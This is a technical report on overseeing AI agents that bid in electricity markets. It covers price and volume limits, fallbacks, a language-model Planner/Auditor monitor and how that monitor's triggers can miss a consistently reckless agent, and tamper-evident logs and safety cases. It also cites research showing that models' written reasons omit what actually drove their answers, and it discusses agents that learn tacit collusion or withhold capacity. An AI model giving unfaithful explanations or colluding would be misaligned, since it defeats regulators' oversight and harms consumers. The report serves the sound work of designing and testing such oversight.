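A faulty bid takes effect within minutes, whereas knowing whose software to examine helps a regulator only over months. An oversight layer checks an agent's proposed action before it is executed. The layer can block the action, change it, pass control to a simpler program or ask a person. It has to finish before the market's deadline. Stopping the agent isn't always safe, because it usually has commitments to meet.

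### Price limits, volume limits and pre-trade checks

The simplest check compares each bid with fixed limits. The owner of a 50 MW battery might block any offer above 50 MW and any bid below −€500 per MWh. The check takes a fraction of a second and still works when the agent's forecast is badly wrong. The trade publication GRIP reports a €16,000 fine for Futugrid Technologies, which placed a bid at −€9,999 per MWh. A price limit would have blocked that bid whether a person or a program chose it.

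Article 5a of REMIT already requires algorithmic traders in the EU to set suitable limits. *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, traces the article to a similar one in the EU's rules for financial markets. The duty also covers programs bought from outside suppliers, according to the *Market Surveillance Newsletter December 2024* from Nord Pool, a European power exchange. A battery owner therefore can't leave limits entirely to the autobidder company.

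A fixed limit doesn't account for the battery's current state. If the 50 MW battery holds only 20 MWh, an offer of 50 MW for a full hour still passes the volume limit. A pre-trade check catches this by comparing the offer with the state of charge and any capacity already sold as standby. The check can still fail if the data is faulty, and checking one bid at a time can't reveal baseline inflation.

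### Five minutes or an hour

Software can run these checks in any electricity market, but people are much slower. A trader who had to approve every bid for ten batteries in the NEM would have 30 seconds per battery in each five-minute interval to judge 20 quantities. In an hourly market, the trader would have six minutes per battery, enough to question an odd bid but probably not to recalculate it. In either market, a tired trader may start approving bids without checking them.

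Human approval works better for slower decisions. Sellers in the NEM set their prices the day before, so a person could review the prices once a day and leave software to check the quantities. A person can also approve the program before it trades. Nord Pool's *REMIT best practice*, an industry guidance document, treats this approval separately from monitoring after deployment.

A second AI model can check the agent's actions faster than a person can, but not as fast as a fixed limit. A language model usually answers within seconds, which is fast enough for a five-minute market but too slow to control a battery that must respond to a sudden drop in frequency. Its answer can also arrive late or in an unusable form, so the system needs a rule for what to do when it has no usable answer in time.

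### What a safe fallback has to do

A fallback that stops the agent and leaves the battery idle can prevent the battery from delivering energy it has already sold. For example, if the battery has sold 20 MWh for delivery between 6 and 7 p.m. and a monitor stops it at 6 p.m., the grid is 20 MWh short. The owner then faces an imbalance charge or, in Australia, a breach of the market rules.

Stopping many agents at once is more dangerous than stopping one. Each of the two largest bidding programs in the NEM runs more than 2 GW of batteries. If the supplier of either program found a fault during the evening peak and stopped all its agents, the grid could lose as much power at once as several large generating units produce.

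A safer fallback keeps the battery delivering what it has already sold, for as long as it physically can, and replaces the agent's new offers with a simple set of bids approved in advance. If the battery has to leave the market, it reduces its output gradually. An overheating battery, however, has to stop at once, whatever the imbalance costs.

Home devices also need a carefully chosen fallback for when they lose contact with their agent. If ten car chargers lose contact and all stop, the drivers wake up to uncharged cars. If they all switch to their full 7 kW, they draw 70 kW and overload a 40 kW feeder. Charging at a steady 3 kW draws only 30 kW in total and still gives each car 21 kWh in seven hours. Somebody has to choose this rate for the whole street in advance, because a charger can't detect how many others have also lost contact.

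A simple fallback can still be unsafe, so it needs testing too. In the solar market studied by Ou and colleagues, switching from any agent trained with the full reward to the fixed rule would have increased artificial liquidity on average.

### Switching when the agent is out of its depth

A monitor also has to decide when to use the fallback. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested one method on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points. Several neural networks predict the total reward that will follow the agent's proposed action. They tend to agree in conditions like those in training, so strong disagreement suggests that the agent is in unfamiliar territory:

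*disagreement = average of (each prediction − mean prediction)²*

If three networks predict −16, −17 and −18, their disagreement score is 0.67. If they predict −10, −17 and −24, it is 32.7. Zhang's networks predict whole probability distributions instead of single numbers, but the principle is the same. When the score reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser takes over and finds the cheapest settings that respect the electricity network's limits in the current period.

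Zhang set the threshold using simulated cases in which the agent performed badly. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of them, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of separate test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess violation cost in critical cases. With a threshold that caught 80%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%. Switching in a random 61.5% of episodes would remove about 61.5% of the excess at best, so the score helped identify the harmful ones.

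At a setting that detected 95% of unusual days, the best version wrongly flagged about 6% of normal days, which would mean around 21 false alarms in a year of normal days. A standard statistical detector did almost as well, but its scores didn't indicate on which unusual days the agent would lose the most reward. Zhang's score had a correlation of 0.61 with lost reward, while the correlations for the standard detectors were slightly negative.

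The fallback has weaknesses too. Like a shield that looks one step ahead, it may use up stored energy that the network needs later. And if false sensor readings caused the disagreement, an optimiser that uses the same readings will solve the wrong problem.

### A language model as planner and auditor

Ou and colleagues gave a language model two oversight roles in their market, where a learning agent sets the reward allocation α, the liquidity injection ℓ and the burn rate b every hour. The language model wasn't involved in training the agents, so any effect it has comes from changing their actions afterwards.

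The first role, the Planner, reviews supply, demand and risk statistics at the start of each day, then sets an allowed range for each of the three settings. If it caps ℓ at 0.90 and the agent proposes 0.93, the software uses 0.90. The Planner also chooses the thresholds that trigger the second role, the Auditor, and limits how often some of them can trigger it.

The Auditor reviews individual hours. A hard trigger calls it immediately if the physical violation rate is too high, verified supply falls too far short of demand, or slippage is too high. A soft trigger calls it if the agent's settings change too abruptly, but only within a daily budget and after a waiting period:

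*hard = violation rate > τ₁ or (supply − demand) ÷ demand < τ₂ or slippage > τ₃*

*soft = total change in α, ℓ and b > τ₄*

*audit = hard or (soft and audits used < budget and hours since last audit > waiting period)*

Under the full reward, the Planner's thresholds averaged about 0.14 for the violation rate, −0.11 for the shortfall, 3 for slippage and 0.175 for the change in settings. Suppose the agent raises ℓ from 0.40 to 0.65 and cuts b from 0.10 to 0.05. The total change is 0.30, which exceeds the 0.175 threshold and sets off the soft trigger. If the waiting period is two hours and the last audit was at 10 a.m., the Auditor can't review the change at noon but could review a similar one at 1 p.m. A violation rate of 0.20 at noon would trigger an audit immediately, despite the waiting period.

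The Auditor then approves or replaces the proposal, and the software keeps the result within the market's limits. If the model's output is invalid, the run fails. That never happened in the published runs, and a failed run does no harm in a simulator, but a live market would need a working fallback.

A more basic problem is that the paper defines all three hard signals by market conditions, and only the soft trigger depends on what the agent proposes. As a result, even a sensible proposal is audited when market conditions cross a threshold, and a reckless one may go unaudited in an hour when conditions are just within the limits.

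### What the layer changed

Ou and colleagues compared the same agents on the same simulated days with and without the layer. With the full reward, the results were:

| Agent | Steps audited | Audited steps revised | All steps changed | Average change in artificial liquidity (MWh per day) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 34.4% | 96.1% | 98.7% | −0.0074 | 0.0216 |
| SAC | 34.2% | 96.6% | 52.4% | +0.0073 | 0.0110 |
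| DQN | 37.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% | +0.0109 | 0.0252 |

Artificial liquidity fell slightly for PPO and rose slightly for SAC and DQN. The spread was larger than the average change in every case, so the effect varied widely from day to day. Average reward fell slightly for all three agents, and the violation measure V rose slightly. The layer made the settings of SAC and DQN steadier from hour to hour but PPO's less steady.

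The layer changed nearly all of PPO's actions, although the Auditor revised only about a third of them. The Planner's limits probably caused most of the other changes. PPO often chose values at the edge of the permitted range, so even slightly tighter limits would alter them.

The agents also injected more liquidity with the oversight layer than without it. The average injection rose from 0.40 to 0.48 for PPO, from 0.43 to 0.47 for SAC and from 0.52 to 0.58 for DQN. This may explain why artificial liquidity didn't fall consistently.

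The layer did somewhat better with agents trained without the physics penalty. It reduced their mean artificial liquidity by 5.5%, from 0.2012 to 0.1901 MWh a day, with most of the reduction coming from the PPO agents. Including the penalty in training reduced the mean to 0.1146 MWh without any oversight, a reduction nearly eight times as large. The researchers reasonably conclude that the layer can't make up for a misspecified reward.

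The Auditor also intervened less often with these agents, even though they produced more artificial liquidity. It reviewed 27% to 30% of their actions, compared with 34% to 37% under the full reward. The agents kept the liquidity injection high and changed it little, so they rarely set off the soft trigger. A consistently wrong agent can therefore prompt fewer interventions than one that is adjusting to new conditions.

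### Does the Auditor detect risk?

An auditor that revises more than 95% of the proposals it reviews may be excellent or useless, depending on how many were dangerous. Suppose it revises 96 of 100 proposals. If all 100 were dangerous, it missed only four. If 30 were dangerous and it caught them all, it also revised 66 of the 70 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 94%.

Ou and colleagues haven't yet measured false alarms. They plan to give the Auditor actions already known to be safe, compare it with a version that can only approve, and test each trigger separately. They also describe a rule-based version of the layer but report no results for it. Those results would matter because a single rule, such as "when a trigger fires, lower ℓ", might work as well as the language model.

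The published trigger counts add to the doubt. The shortfall condition held in 44% of steps for every agent. Night makes up about 46% of an April day in the simulated cities, so this trigger may mostly detect nighttime. No settings the Auditor chooses can create solar energy at night. By the published formula, each of these steps should have led to an audit, but the Auditor reviewed fewer than 44% of all steps. The software may have applied limits that the formula leaves out, or the researchers may have counted the triggers from different data.

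There is weak evidence that the layer responded to risk. For all three agents, artificial liquidity rose less than expected from the higher average settings, and for PPO it fell. This could be because the layer was stricter in hours with false reports, or because the Planner cut off PPO's highest values, which add the most artificial liquidity. Telling these explanations apart would require hour-by-hour results.

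Counting interventions is a poor substitute for measuring false alarms in other systems too. Malik interprets frequent vetoes by a safety shield as a sign that the policy fits its limits badly, but an oversensitive shield would also veto often. On the larger of Malik's simulated grids, a controller with 18.8 vetoes per run reached a peak line loading of 0.91, while a learned policy with no shield reached 0.88. Many vetoes can therefore accompany a result that is no better, but this comparison doesn't prove that the vetoes did harm, because the preprint gives conflicting descriptions of the policy behind the shield.

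### Should binding decisions follow fixed rules?

Ou and colleagues favour learned control, with physical penalties in training and an overseer during operation. In *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market*, a doctoral thesis from Imperial College London, Sweeney (2025) instead proposes a market in which AI makes no binding decisions. A formula sets prices according to scarcity. During a shortage, published rules share out energy based on each customer's chosen service level and how much flexibility they have provided, while protecting essential demand. AI could help test these rules, diagnose problems and explain results, but it couldn't allocate energy or settle payments.

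Sweeney wants market rules that people can test, version and replay on real data. A household that lost supply could then check whether the operator had applied the rule correctly, and a regulator could try a new rule on last winter's data before approving it. A language-model overseer makes this harder because it may not give the same answer to the same request twice. The household could reproduce a decision made by a trained neural network with fixed weights, but the decision would come without a stated reason that the household could challenge.

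Fixed rules can be badly chosen, as in the solar market, and participants can game published ones, as Rumford Paper did with its baseline. Sweeney's results come from simulations, and the thesis leaves systematic sensitivity tests to future work.

The simulations of learned control provide some support for both views. In the solar market, the myopic rule, which used neither learning nor oversight, produced 0.1009 MWh of artificial liquidity a day. With the language-model layer, PPO (0.1379 MWh) and DQN (0.1406 MWh) did worse than the rule, but SAC (0.0759 MWh) did better. In Zhang's network, a conventional optimiser that planned offline avoided every violation and had lower operating costs than the learned controller. The optimiser didn't have to produce each answer in time for live operation, so the comparison doesn't show whether it could replace the controller there.

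The two views conflict less over trading agents. In the NEM, software can already choose bids, and AEMO uses its dispatch calculation to decide which ones to accept. A learning agent can bid badly or use market power, but it can't change how the market treats everyone else's bids. The views conflict mainly over agents that set market terms or ration shared capacity. For these, the case for fixed rules is currently stronger, because participants can't avoid a bad decision and the solar benchmark doesn't show that a learned agent with an overseer reliably beats a simple rule.

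An AI system could still propose the next day's settings for the operator to approve and publish in advance. The market would lose some ability to adjust from hour to hour, but participants would know the terms before they traded. The operator would need enough time and information to reject a bad proposal. Otherwise, participants would learn as little from its approval as from the Auditor's near-constant revisions.

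## Accountable logs after deployment

Oversight software acts before a bid or setting takes effect. Once something has gone wrong, a household, a competitor or a regulator has to work out what happened, usually from an audit log, a record of what an agent observed, proposed and did. Most software keeps some kind of log. An accountable log lets an outsider

- reconstruct a decision, by seeing what the agent knew, proposed and did
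- replay it, by running the same software on the same inputs
- attribute it to a version of the software and to a responsible person or company
- detect whether anybody has altered the record since

Many logs support only part of an audit. For example, a regulator can use a spreadsheet of past bids to reconstruct what a company offered, but can't replay the decisions behind those bids or tell whether an employee later edited the file.

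### What the log has to contain

Suppose a battery sells energy for the hour from 6 p.m. and delivers less than it sold. A useful log entry would look like this:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Bid calculated at 4:50:12 p.m. | What the agent could have known |
| Observations and their source | 20 MWh stored, from the battery's sensor | Whether the data was right |
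| Software version | Policy 3.2, installed by the supplier on 1 May | Which program decided, and who installed it |
| Instructions | Maximize profit and keep no reserve, set by the owner | What people asked for |
| Proposed action | Sell 30 MW at $80 | What the agent would have done alone |
| Checks triggered | Only 19 MWh deliverable | Whether the oversight layer worked |
| Executed action | Sell 19 MW at $80 | What reached the market |
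| Market result | 19 MW accepted at $90 | Who gained and who paid |
| Meter reading | 16 MWh delivered | Whether the energy existed |

The agent offered too much, a check corrected the offer, and the market accepted it. Everything looks fine until the last row, where the meter reading shows that 3 MWh is missing. If the battery's charge sensor still shows about 3 MWh when the battery is empty, it was probably reading too high from the start, and the agent isn't to blame.

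The log also needs entries for intervals in which the agent offered little or nothing. When seller A withheld 20 MW in the three-seller market, that capacity never appeared in a sale, so a record of sales alone would omit the withholding.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. A battery in the NEM operates through about 525,600 five-minute intervals in five years. At one 10-kilobyte entry per interval, the log would take up roughly 5 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card.

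### Replaying a decision

To replay a decision, an investigator needs the exact inputs, the policy and its settings, and any random numbers the program used. A neural network with fixed weights should then give the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between computers. If the agent keeps learning, its weights change, so the company also has to keep a copy of the weights from the time of the decision. This is easy for small agents, since a network the size of those in *GradMAP*, with a single output, has only 161 parameters.

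Language models are harder to replay, especially when another company hosts them. In their simulated solar market, where a language model oversees a learning agent, Ou and colleagues kept the model (ChatGPT 5.5 mini), the prompt templates, and the random seeds of the agents and simulator fixed. They still don't assume that the hosted model gives identical answers to identical requests.

One solution is to log every model response that the system accepts. Fixed rules then turn the response into market settings, so an outsider can replay everything that followed from it without calling the model again. The outsider cannot reliably reproduce the model's own choice, because a second call might produce a different answer, or the supplier might have withdrawn the model.

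Replay is also limited in a real market because an investigator can find out what the agent would have bid with a different forecast, but not how every other trader would have responded.

### One published audit trace

Ou and colleagues publish one entry from their logs in detail. It comes from a PPO agent trained without the physics penalty, in the sixth episode at hour 15. The agent proposed three settings, and the language-model layer changed them:

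| Setting | Agent's proposal | Final setting | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward allocation α | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.001 |
| Liquidity injection ℓ | 0.931 | 0.200 | 0.731 |
| Burn rate b | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Total | | | 0.932 |

The entry also contains a violation rate of 0.14, a supply-demand gap of 1.97 and a slippage of 0.72. According to its written explanation, the violation rate exceeded the audit threshold, so the Auditor tightened the allocation to limit the market's exposure to unsafe supply.

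The published entry shows what the agent proposed, what the market executed and the Auditor's stated reason for intervening. By the benchmark's formulas, the new settings reduced the false energy entering the pool by about 95% and the verified energy by 79%. They also removed the burn rate's effect on demand, raising demand from 84% of its original level to 100%. The pool therefore had less energy to meet higher demand. The entry doesn't include the market result, so a reader can't tell whether any buyers got less energy than they needed.

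A reader also cannot check the stated reason, because the entry leaves out that day's threshold for the violation rate. The threshold averaged 0.144 for this agent and setting, and a rate of 0.14, rounded to two decimals, could be just above or just below a threshold near that average. The complete log should settle this, because the researchers record the Planner's thresholds at the start of each day.

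The gap is confusing too. Ou and colleagues present 1.97 as a sign of elevated risk, but their audit formula is

*gap = (verified supply − demand) ÷ demand*

By this formula, 1.97 means that verified supply was almost three times demand. A shortage would give a negative number. The agent's observations include another supply-demand gap, but the paper gives no formula for it. It is unclear which of the two the entry contains. A unit and a precise field name would have prevented the confusion.

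It is also unclear how much of the change came from the Auditor. The total of 0.932 compares the agent's original proposal with the final settings, and the Planner may have limited the proposal before the Auditor reviewed it. If the Planner capped ℓ at 0.90 and b at 0.15 that day, which would fit the usual range of settings in these runs, it would account for about 0.08 of the change and the Auditor for about 0.85. To show how much each contributed, the log has to include the proposal after each step.

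An outsider would also struggle to identify which day the entry describes. The experiment used three random seeds, and the entry includes neither the seed nor the calendar date, so nobody can match it to the weather or to the false reports in the data.

The paper calls the entry representative, but the entry's total change is more than eight times the average of 0.111 for the same agent and setting. The entry shows what the log contains, but not how large a typical intervention is.

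### Hash chains and shared ledgers

A company under investigation has an obvious reason to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short code, and it calculates each code from the new record and the previous code:

*new hash = H(previous hash, new record)*

In a toy hash chain, each hash is the remainder after multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the new record, and dividing by 97. Starting from 0, the records 40, 25 and 30 produce the hashes 40, 14 and 31. If somebody later changes the first record to 20, the hashes become 20, 68 and 21. An outsider who kept only the final hash, 31, can tell that the log has changed.

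Tampering is easy to hide in the toy version, because changing the last record from 30 to 40 brings the final hash back to 31. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, finding a replacement record that gives the same hash is practically impossible.

A company that controls an entire hash-chained log can change a record and recalculate every later hash. The chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a recent hash. For example, a battery owner could send the latest hash to the market operator every hour, and could then rewrite at most the last hour of records without detection.

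A hash chain doesn't identify who wrote a record; that requires a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The chain also remains valid if the agent never recorded an event. Numbering the entries and requiring one for every market interval would at least make missing entries visible.

In a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, many participants keep copies of the chain and follow a common procedure for adding records. A single participant can't change past records because the altered copy would no longer match the others. This is useful when neighbours trade without an operator they all trust. Where a trusted operator exists, sending it the hashes provides much the same protection with a simpler system.

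As in the *SolarChain* market, a ledger also preserves false readings, such as 5 kWh from a home that exported only 3 kWh. Leotlela, Ledwaba and Coetzee, in *A Trust Framework for Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets*, note that blockchain alone does not guarantee that participants are trustworthy. The threats they list include impersonated meters, physical sabotage and the sale of the same energy more than once. They rate all of these as high risk, based on judgment rather than measurement. They also find that several of the most cited designs for such markets don't protect the devices themselves.

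Checking a household's meter reading requires a second instrument that the household doesn't control. If ten homes claim to have exported a total of 50 kWh and the meter on their shared feeder registers 40 kWh, line losses are unlikely to explain the difference. Even when a reading is false, an unaltered record of it is useful because it proves what data the agent received. Selling 5 kWh was a reasonable decision if the agent had received a reading of 5 kWh, but not if the reading was 3 kWh.

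### Is a written reason evidence of why the software acted?

The language model in the solar market writes a reason for each decision, but the market software reads only the decision and the new settings. Ou and colleagues keep the reasons as audit evidence, although nothing in the software ensures that they match the settings.

The reason given in the published entry covers the cut in liquidity but not the burn rate, which accounts for more than a fifth of the total change. The required format also puts the decision and the new settings before the reason. If the model filled in the fields in that order, as language models usually do, it chose the numbers before it began to explain them.

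A model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on multiple-choice questions that came with a hint about the answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. These models date from early 2025 and the questions had nothing to do with electricity, so a market auditor can't apply the percentages to trading or dispatch agents.

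An investigator can run a similar test on an auditor. Suppose the auditor cuts ℓ to 0.200 and its stated reason is a violation rate of 0.14. The investigator lowers the rate to 0.05, leaves everything else the same and reruns the auditor several times, because its answers may vary. If it still cuts ℓ to 0.200, the violation rate probably wasn't the reason for the cut. This test matters for the solar market's Auditor, which revised 83% of the proposals it reviewed from this kind of PPO agent, so one sensible explanation is weak evidence that it detected a particular danger.

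The Auditor's reason also can't explain the original proposal. The learning agent produced 0.931 without any written explanation, so a language model's comment on that number is only a guess. Replaying the agent with different inputs would be more informative.

The same problem could affect the reasons sellers in the NEM must give when they change a bid. A program can produce the words "forecast price changed" every time. Those words are useful evidence only if the log contains the old and new forecasts, and a replay confirms that the change in forecast led to the new bid.

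Written reasons can still matter in an investigation because they show what warnings people received. If an auditor reported unsafe supply every afternoon for a month and nobody responded, the company can hardly claim it didn't know, even if the auditor's explanations of its own behaviour were unreliable.

### Household privacy and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to explain how an agent ran a home battery also reveals a lot about the household. Half-hourly consumption data show when people get up, cook and go on holiday, and a car charger's records show when they come home.

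Replacing names with account numbers isn't enough to protect privacy. Leotlela and colleagues warn that someone can link records in an open ledger to real people. A neighbour who knows a family was away for the first two weeks of August can look for the account that used almost no electricity in those weeks, then read the rest of its history.

It is safer to keep the detailed log with the household or its aggregator and share only the hashes, but someone could still work out a simple record from its hash. If a record contains only a reading between 0.0 and 9.9 kWh, anyone can hash all 100 possible readings and find the match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

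This arrangement also helps with deletion. EU data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger that nobody can edit. If the ledger holds only a hash, the aggregator can delete the reading and its random number, and the remaining hash is of little use to anyone. However, nobody can then investigate the decision that used the reading.

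A regulator often doesn't need household records at first. If an aggregator raises the baselines of 5,000 homes by 1 kWh each at 7 p.m., their combined consumption rises by 5 MWh in that hour. The regulator can see this in the total and ask for household records only if the pattern looks suspicious.

A battery's log contains commercial secrets, such as its owner's price forecasts, estimates of what stored energy is worth and risk limits. Publishing these would let competitors copy the owner's strategy and could make tacit collusion easier. Keeping the log confidential but letting the regulator demand it avoids both problems, though it prevents outside researchers from checking the regulator's conclusions.

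### Who has to keep records

In the United States, sellers permitted to charge market prices must keep for five years "all data and information upon which" they billed those prices, as quoted in FindLaw's *Market behavior rules*. The rule also covers prices they report to price indices. FERC's *Revisions to Record Retention Requirements for Unbundled Sales Service* (2006) extended the period from three years to five, which is also the general American time limit for seeking civil penalties.

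The rule concerns the basis for bills, so it only partly fits an agent's log. An accepted bid clearly affects a bill, but a rejected bid, or 20 MW that the agent never offered, does not produce one. These may still be the best evidence of withholding.

According to Baker Botts, the prompts and instructions that FERC advises AI traders to keep may count as trade data under the five-year rule. If they do, a company that treats the advice as optional could be breaking a binding rule. Replaying a bid also requires the inputs and the trained model. For an agent that learns from profit, the closest equivalent to a prompt is its reward formula.

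In the EU, REMIT's requirement that algorithmic traders notify regulators took effect on 7 May 2024, according to ACER's *Second open letter revised REMIT*. Nord Pool lists documentation among the other requirements, and a company's records must be good enough for the regulator to check compliance. But the documents that the regulator can request mostly describe the trading system in general, so a company might have all of them and still be unable to explain a particular bid.

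Financial law is more specific about orders. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives* describes British rules that require firms to record their orders, strategies, limits and tests. These rules cover trading in financial contracts, so a company that uses one agent for physical electricity and another for derivatives may have to keep different records for each.

The EU's AI Act has the most direct logging duties. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that provide these systems (Article 19) or use them (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which may exclude many trading agents. Six months is also short for a market investigation, since regulators may notice a pattern only after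 a year of unusual prices.

A small community market might fall outside all of these rules, but its members could write a logging duty into the agreement they all sign when they join.

### Telling coincidence, collusion and error apart

Suppose the competing batteries X and Y again both hold back energy at 5 p.m. With accountable logs, an investigator could look for the cause by changing one input at a time in a copy of X's software:

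| Possible cause | What to look for in the log | What to change in the replay | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared forecast | Both agents received the same forecast of $300 at 7 p.m. | Lower X's forecast | X sells more at 5 p.m. |
| Joint optimization | X's program used Y's charge or profit | Remove Y's data and profit | X sells more at 5 p.m. |
| Tacit collusion | X's agent observed past prices or bids | Add a price cut by Y | X cuts its price for a while, then raises it again |
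| Error | X's charge reading disagrees with its meter | Correct the reading | X sells more at 5 p.m. |

A regulator can't easily force a real generator to undercut its rivals, but it can make a copy of the generator's software do so. It could also check whether a generator, X, would have earned more immediately by selling more. If so, and a copy of rival Y's software doesn't respond to the extra sales, poor learning is a better explanation than collusion for X not selling more.

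The results would still need careful interpretation because two causes can operate together. For example, a shared program might use one forecast for everybody and also count their joint profit. A neural network may also react strangely to a price history unlike any it has seen, so the investigator should use price cuts that resemble real ones. Testing for tacit collusion takes many rounds and ideally a copy of Y's agent too, which means getting software from two competitors. It is not yet known how well such tests would work on commercial bidding programs.

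### What regulators would need

FERC already receives a lot of market data, but none of the sources the National Law Review lists records what happened inside a bidding program.

A regulator wouldn't have to read every log. In the 2025 fiscal year, FERC's automatic screens for natural gas trading led to about 1,780 staff reviews, 24 deeper inquiries and one referral for investigation, according to its *FY2025 Report on Enforcement*. If screening narrowed electricity cases similarly, the regulator would need detailed logs for perhaps a few dozen cases a year. But it has to be able to demand those logs before the company deletes them, and a screen that relies on market data alone will miss some cases where a log would have helped.

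To use the logs, the regulator needs a common format and synchronized clocks. If one company's clock is three minutes slow, its response to a competitor's bid can appear to come before the bid. The regulator also needs a working copy of the software and staff who can run it. These needs will grow in Europe, where ACER planned to begin its own cross-border investigations in the second half of 2026 (ACER, *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025*).

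Finally, the regulator needs to know which company holds the records. An autobidder's supplier may hold the forecasts, software versions and rejected proposals, while the battery's owner sees only the final bids. A record-keeping duty on the owner alone is of little use unless the owner's contract gives it access to the supplier's logs. In the NEM, a regulator could obtain much of this evidence by placing the duty directly on the two largest suppliers.

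## Assurance: the evidence needed before and during use

Before an aggregator lets an agent run a thousand home batteries, someone has to decide whether the agent is fit for the job. Assurance means producing evidence, open to challenge, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input from Britain's energy regulator, uses a similar working description: "measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria". It adds that the field has no single agreed definition yet.

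A benchmark score ranks agents on a fixed set of tasks, and conditions on the street where an agent will work may be quite different. A compliance statement is a company's own declaration that it has followed a rule, so the reader has only the company's word. A certificate adds an outside examiner but covers one standard on one date. ISO/IEC 42001, which Ofgem lists among the relevant standards, concerns how an organisation manages its AI systems, so a certified company could still install an agent that overloads a feeder. Scores, statements and certificates can all support an assurance argument, but someone still has to explain why they matter for the particular agent and the place where it will operate.

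### A safety case for a home-battery agent

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each part, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use under given conditions. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s.

Suppose an aggregator wants approval for an agent that trades and dispatches 1,000 home batteries. It claims that the agent won't overload street cables, sell much energy it can't deliver, push up prices or drain the reserve that households want to keep. The claim applies only under these operating conditions:

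- each inverter limits its home's exports to 4 kW, so the homes together export at most 4 MW
- no feeder serves more than ten of these homes, nobody else on it exports, and it can carry 40 kW
- the agent runs one fixed version of its policy, with forecasts from one named supplier
- the market's rules are the same as during testing

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Event that withdraws approval |
|---|---|---|
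| Exports don't overload a feeder | A test of every inverter's limit, and the network operator's rating of the cable | An eleventh exporting home, or a measured flow above 40 kW |
| The agent delivers at least 95% of what it sells on 29 days in 30 | 90 days of metered deliveries without a failure | Four failures within 30 days |
| It doesn't raise prices by holding energy back | Simulation in which prices and rivals react | Growth beyond 4 MW, or the closure of a large competing plant |
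| Households keep a 20% reserve and can override the agent | A test of both functions on every software version | One failed override, or a battery drained below 20% |
| Lost contact leaves the feeder within its limit | Disconnection of all ten homes on a test feeder at once | A home with a different fallback setting |

The table includes the override partly because customers want one. Ofgem's *Understanding consumer attitudes on AI use in the energy sector* (2024) describes workshops with 36 consumers, who generally liked the idea of real-time energy pricing as long as they could override it. Ofgem calls the findings indicative only.

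The feeder part of the claim rests on hardware and a cable rating, so it holds whatever the agent learns. The delivery part is statistical. If an agent fails on a fraction p of days, its chance of getting through n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of days without a failure*

Ninety clean days therefore support a claim that about 29 days in 30 will be clean. Supporting a claim of 999 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years. Running 1,000 batteries at once doesn't shorten this much, because they share the same policy, weather and prices. The formula also assumes that future days will resemble the tested ones, so a 90-day winter trial can't establish how the agent will perform in summer. Even after a clean trial, agents still need physical limits to guard against rare but serious failures.

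An outside reviewer should examine the case's conditions most closely. If one neighbour who isn't a customer exports 5 kW from rooftop panels, the feeder must carry 45 kW even though every inverter in the scheme works perfectly. The aggregator has no meter at that house and might never find out. The network operator could find out, which is a good reason to have the operator review the case before approval.

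### Why back-testing misleads

Back-testing runs an agent on past data and adds up what it would have earned. The method works well for forecasts. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports, citing an independent review, that the start-up Open Climate Fix halved solar forecasting errors for Britain's system operator. Anyone with the old forecasts and meter readings can check such a claim, because a solar forecast doesn't affect the weather.

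Prices do react to bids. One evening in the three-seller market, demand is 115 MW and the recorded price is $90. The aggregator has 4 MW and is considering adding 500 homes to reach 6 MW. A back-test multiplies both quantities by $90 and predicts that hourly revenue will rise from $360 to $540. In the real market, the extra 2 MW would displace seller C and lower the price to $40, so the aggregator would earn $240.

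The back-test also makes the use of market power look like a harmless mistake. Suppose the larger aggregator's agent learns to offer only 4 of its 6 MW. In the back-test this costs the owner $180 an hour, so a reviewer would conclude that the agent is too cautious. In the market it earns the owner an extra $120 and costs consumers $5,750.

Back-tests miss collusion in the same way. In the earlier example, two sellers each offered at $80 and made $3,000 an hour. If an agent undercuts at $79 for three hours, a back-test credits it with $17,700 because the rival's recorded offers stay at $80. A live rival would punish the agent by dropping to $20 after the first hour, leaving it with $5,900 in total, less than the $9,000 it would have made at $80. In a back-test, an agent that has learned to sustain the high price will therefore appear to keep missing an easy profit.

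Back-testing is worth doing first because it takes few resources and quickly catches software crashes, impossible bids and absurd responses to a price spike. But a good result shouldn't count as evidence about anything the agent's actions can change.

### What the other tests add

| Test | What responds to the agent | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-testing | Nothing | Software errors, impossible bids | Price impact and collusion |
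| Reactive simulation | Simulated prices and rivals | Withholding, punishment of price cuts | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Adversarial tests | A tester searching for failures | Rare faults, payment loopholes | Failures outside the search |
| Shadow operation | Nothing, although the data are live | Late data, missed deadlines | The consequences of acting |
| Staged release | The real market and grid | Device faults, missed deliveries | Effects that need full size |

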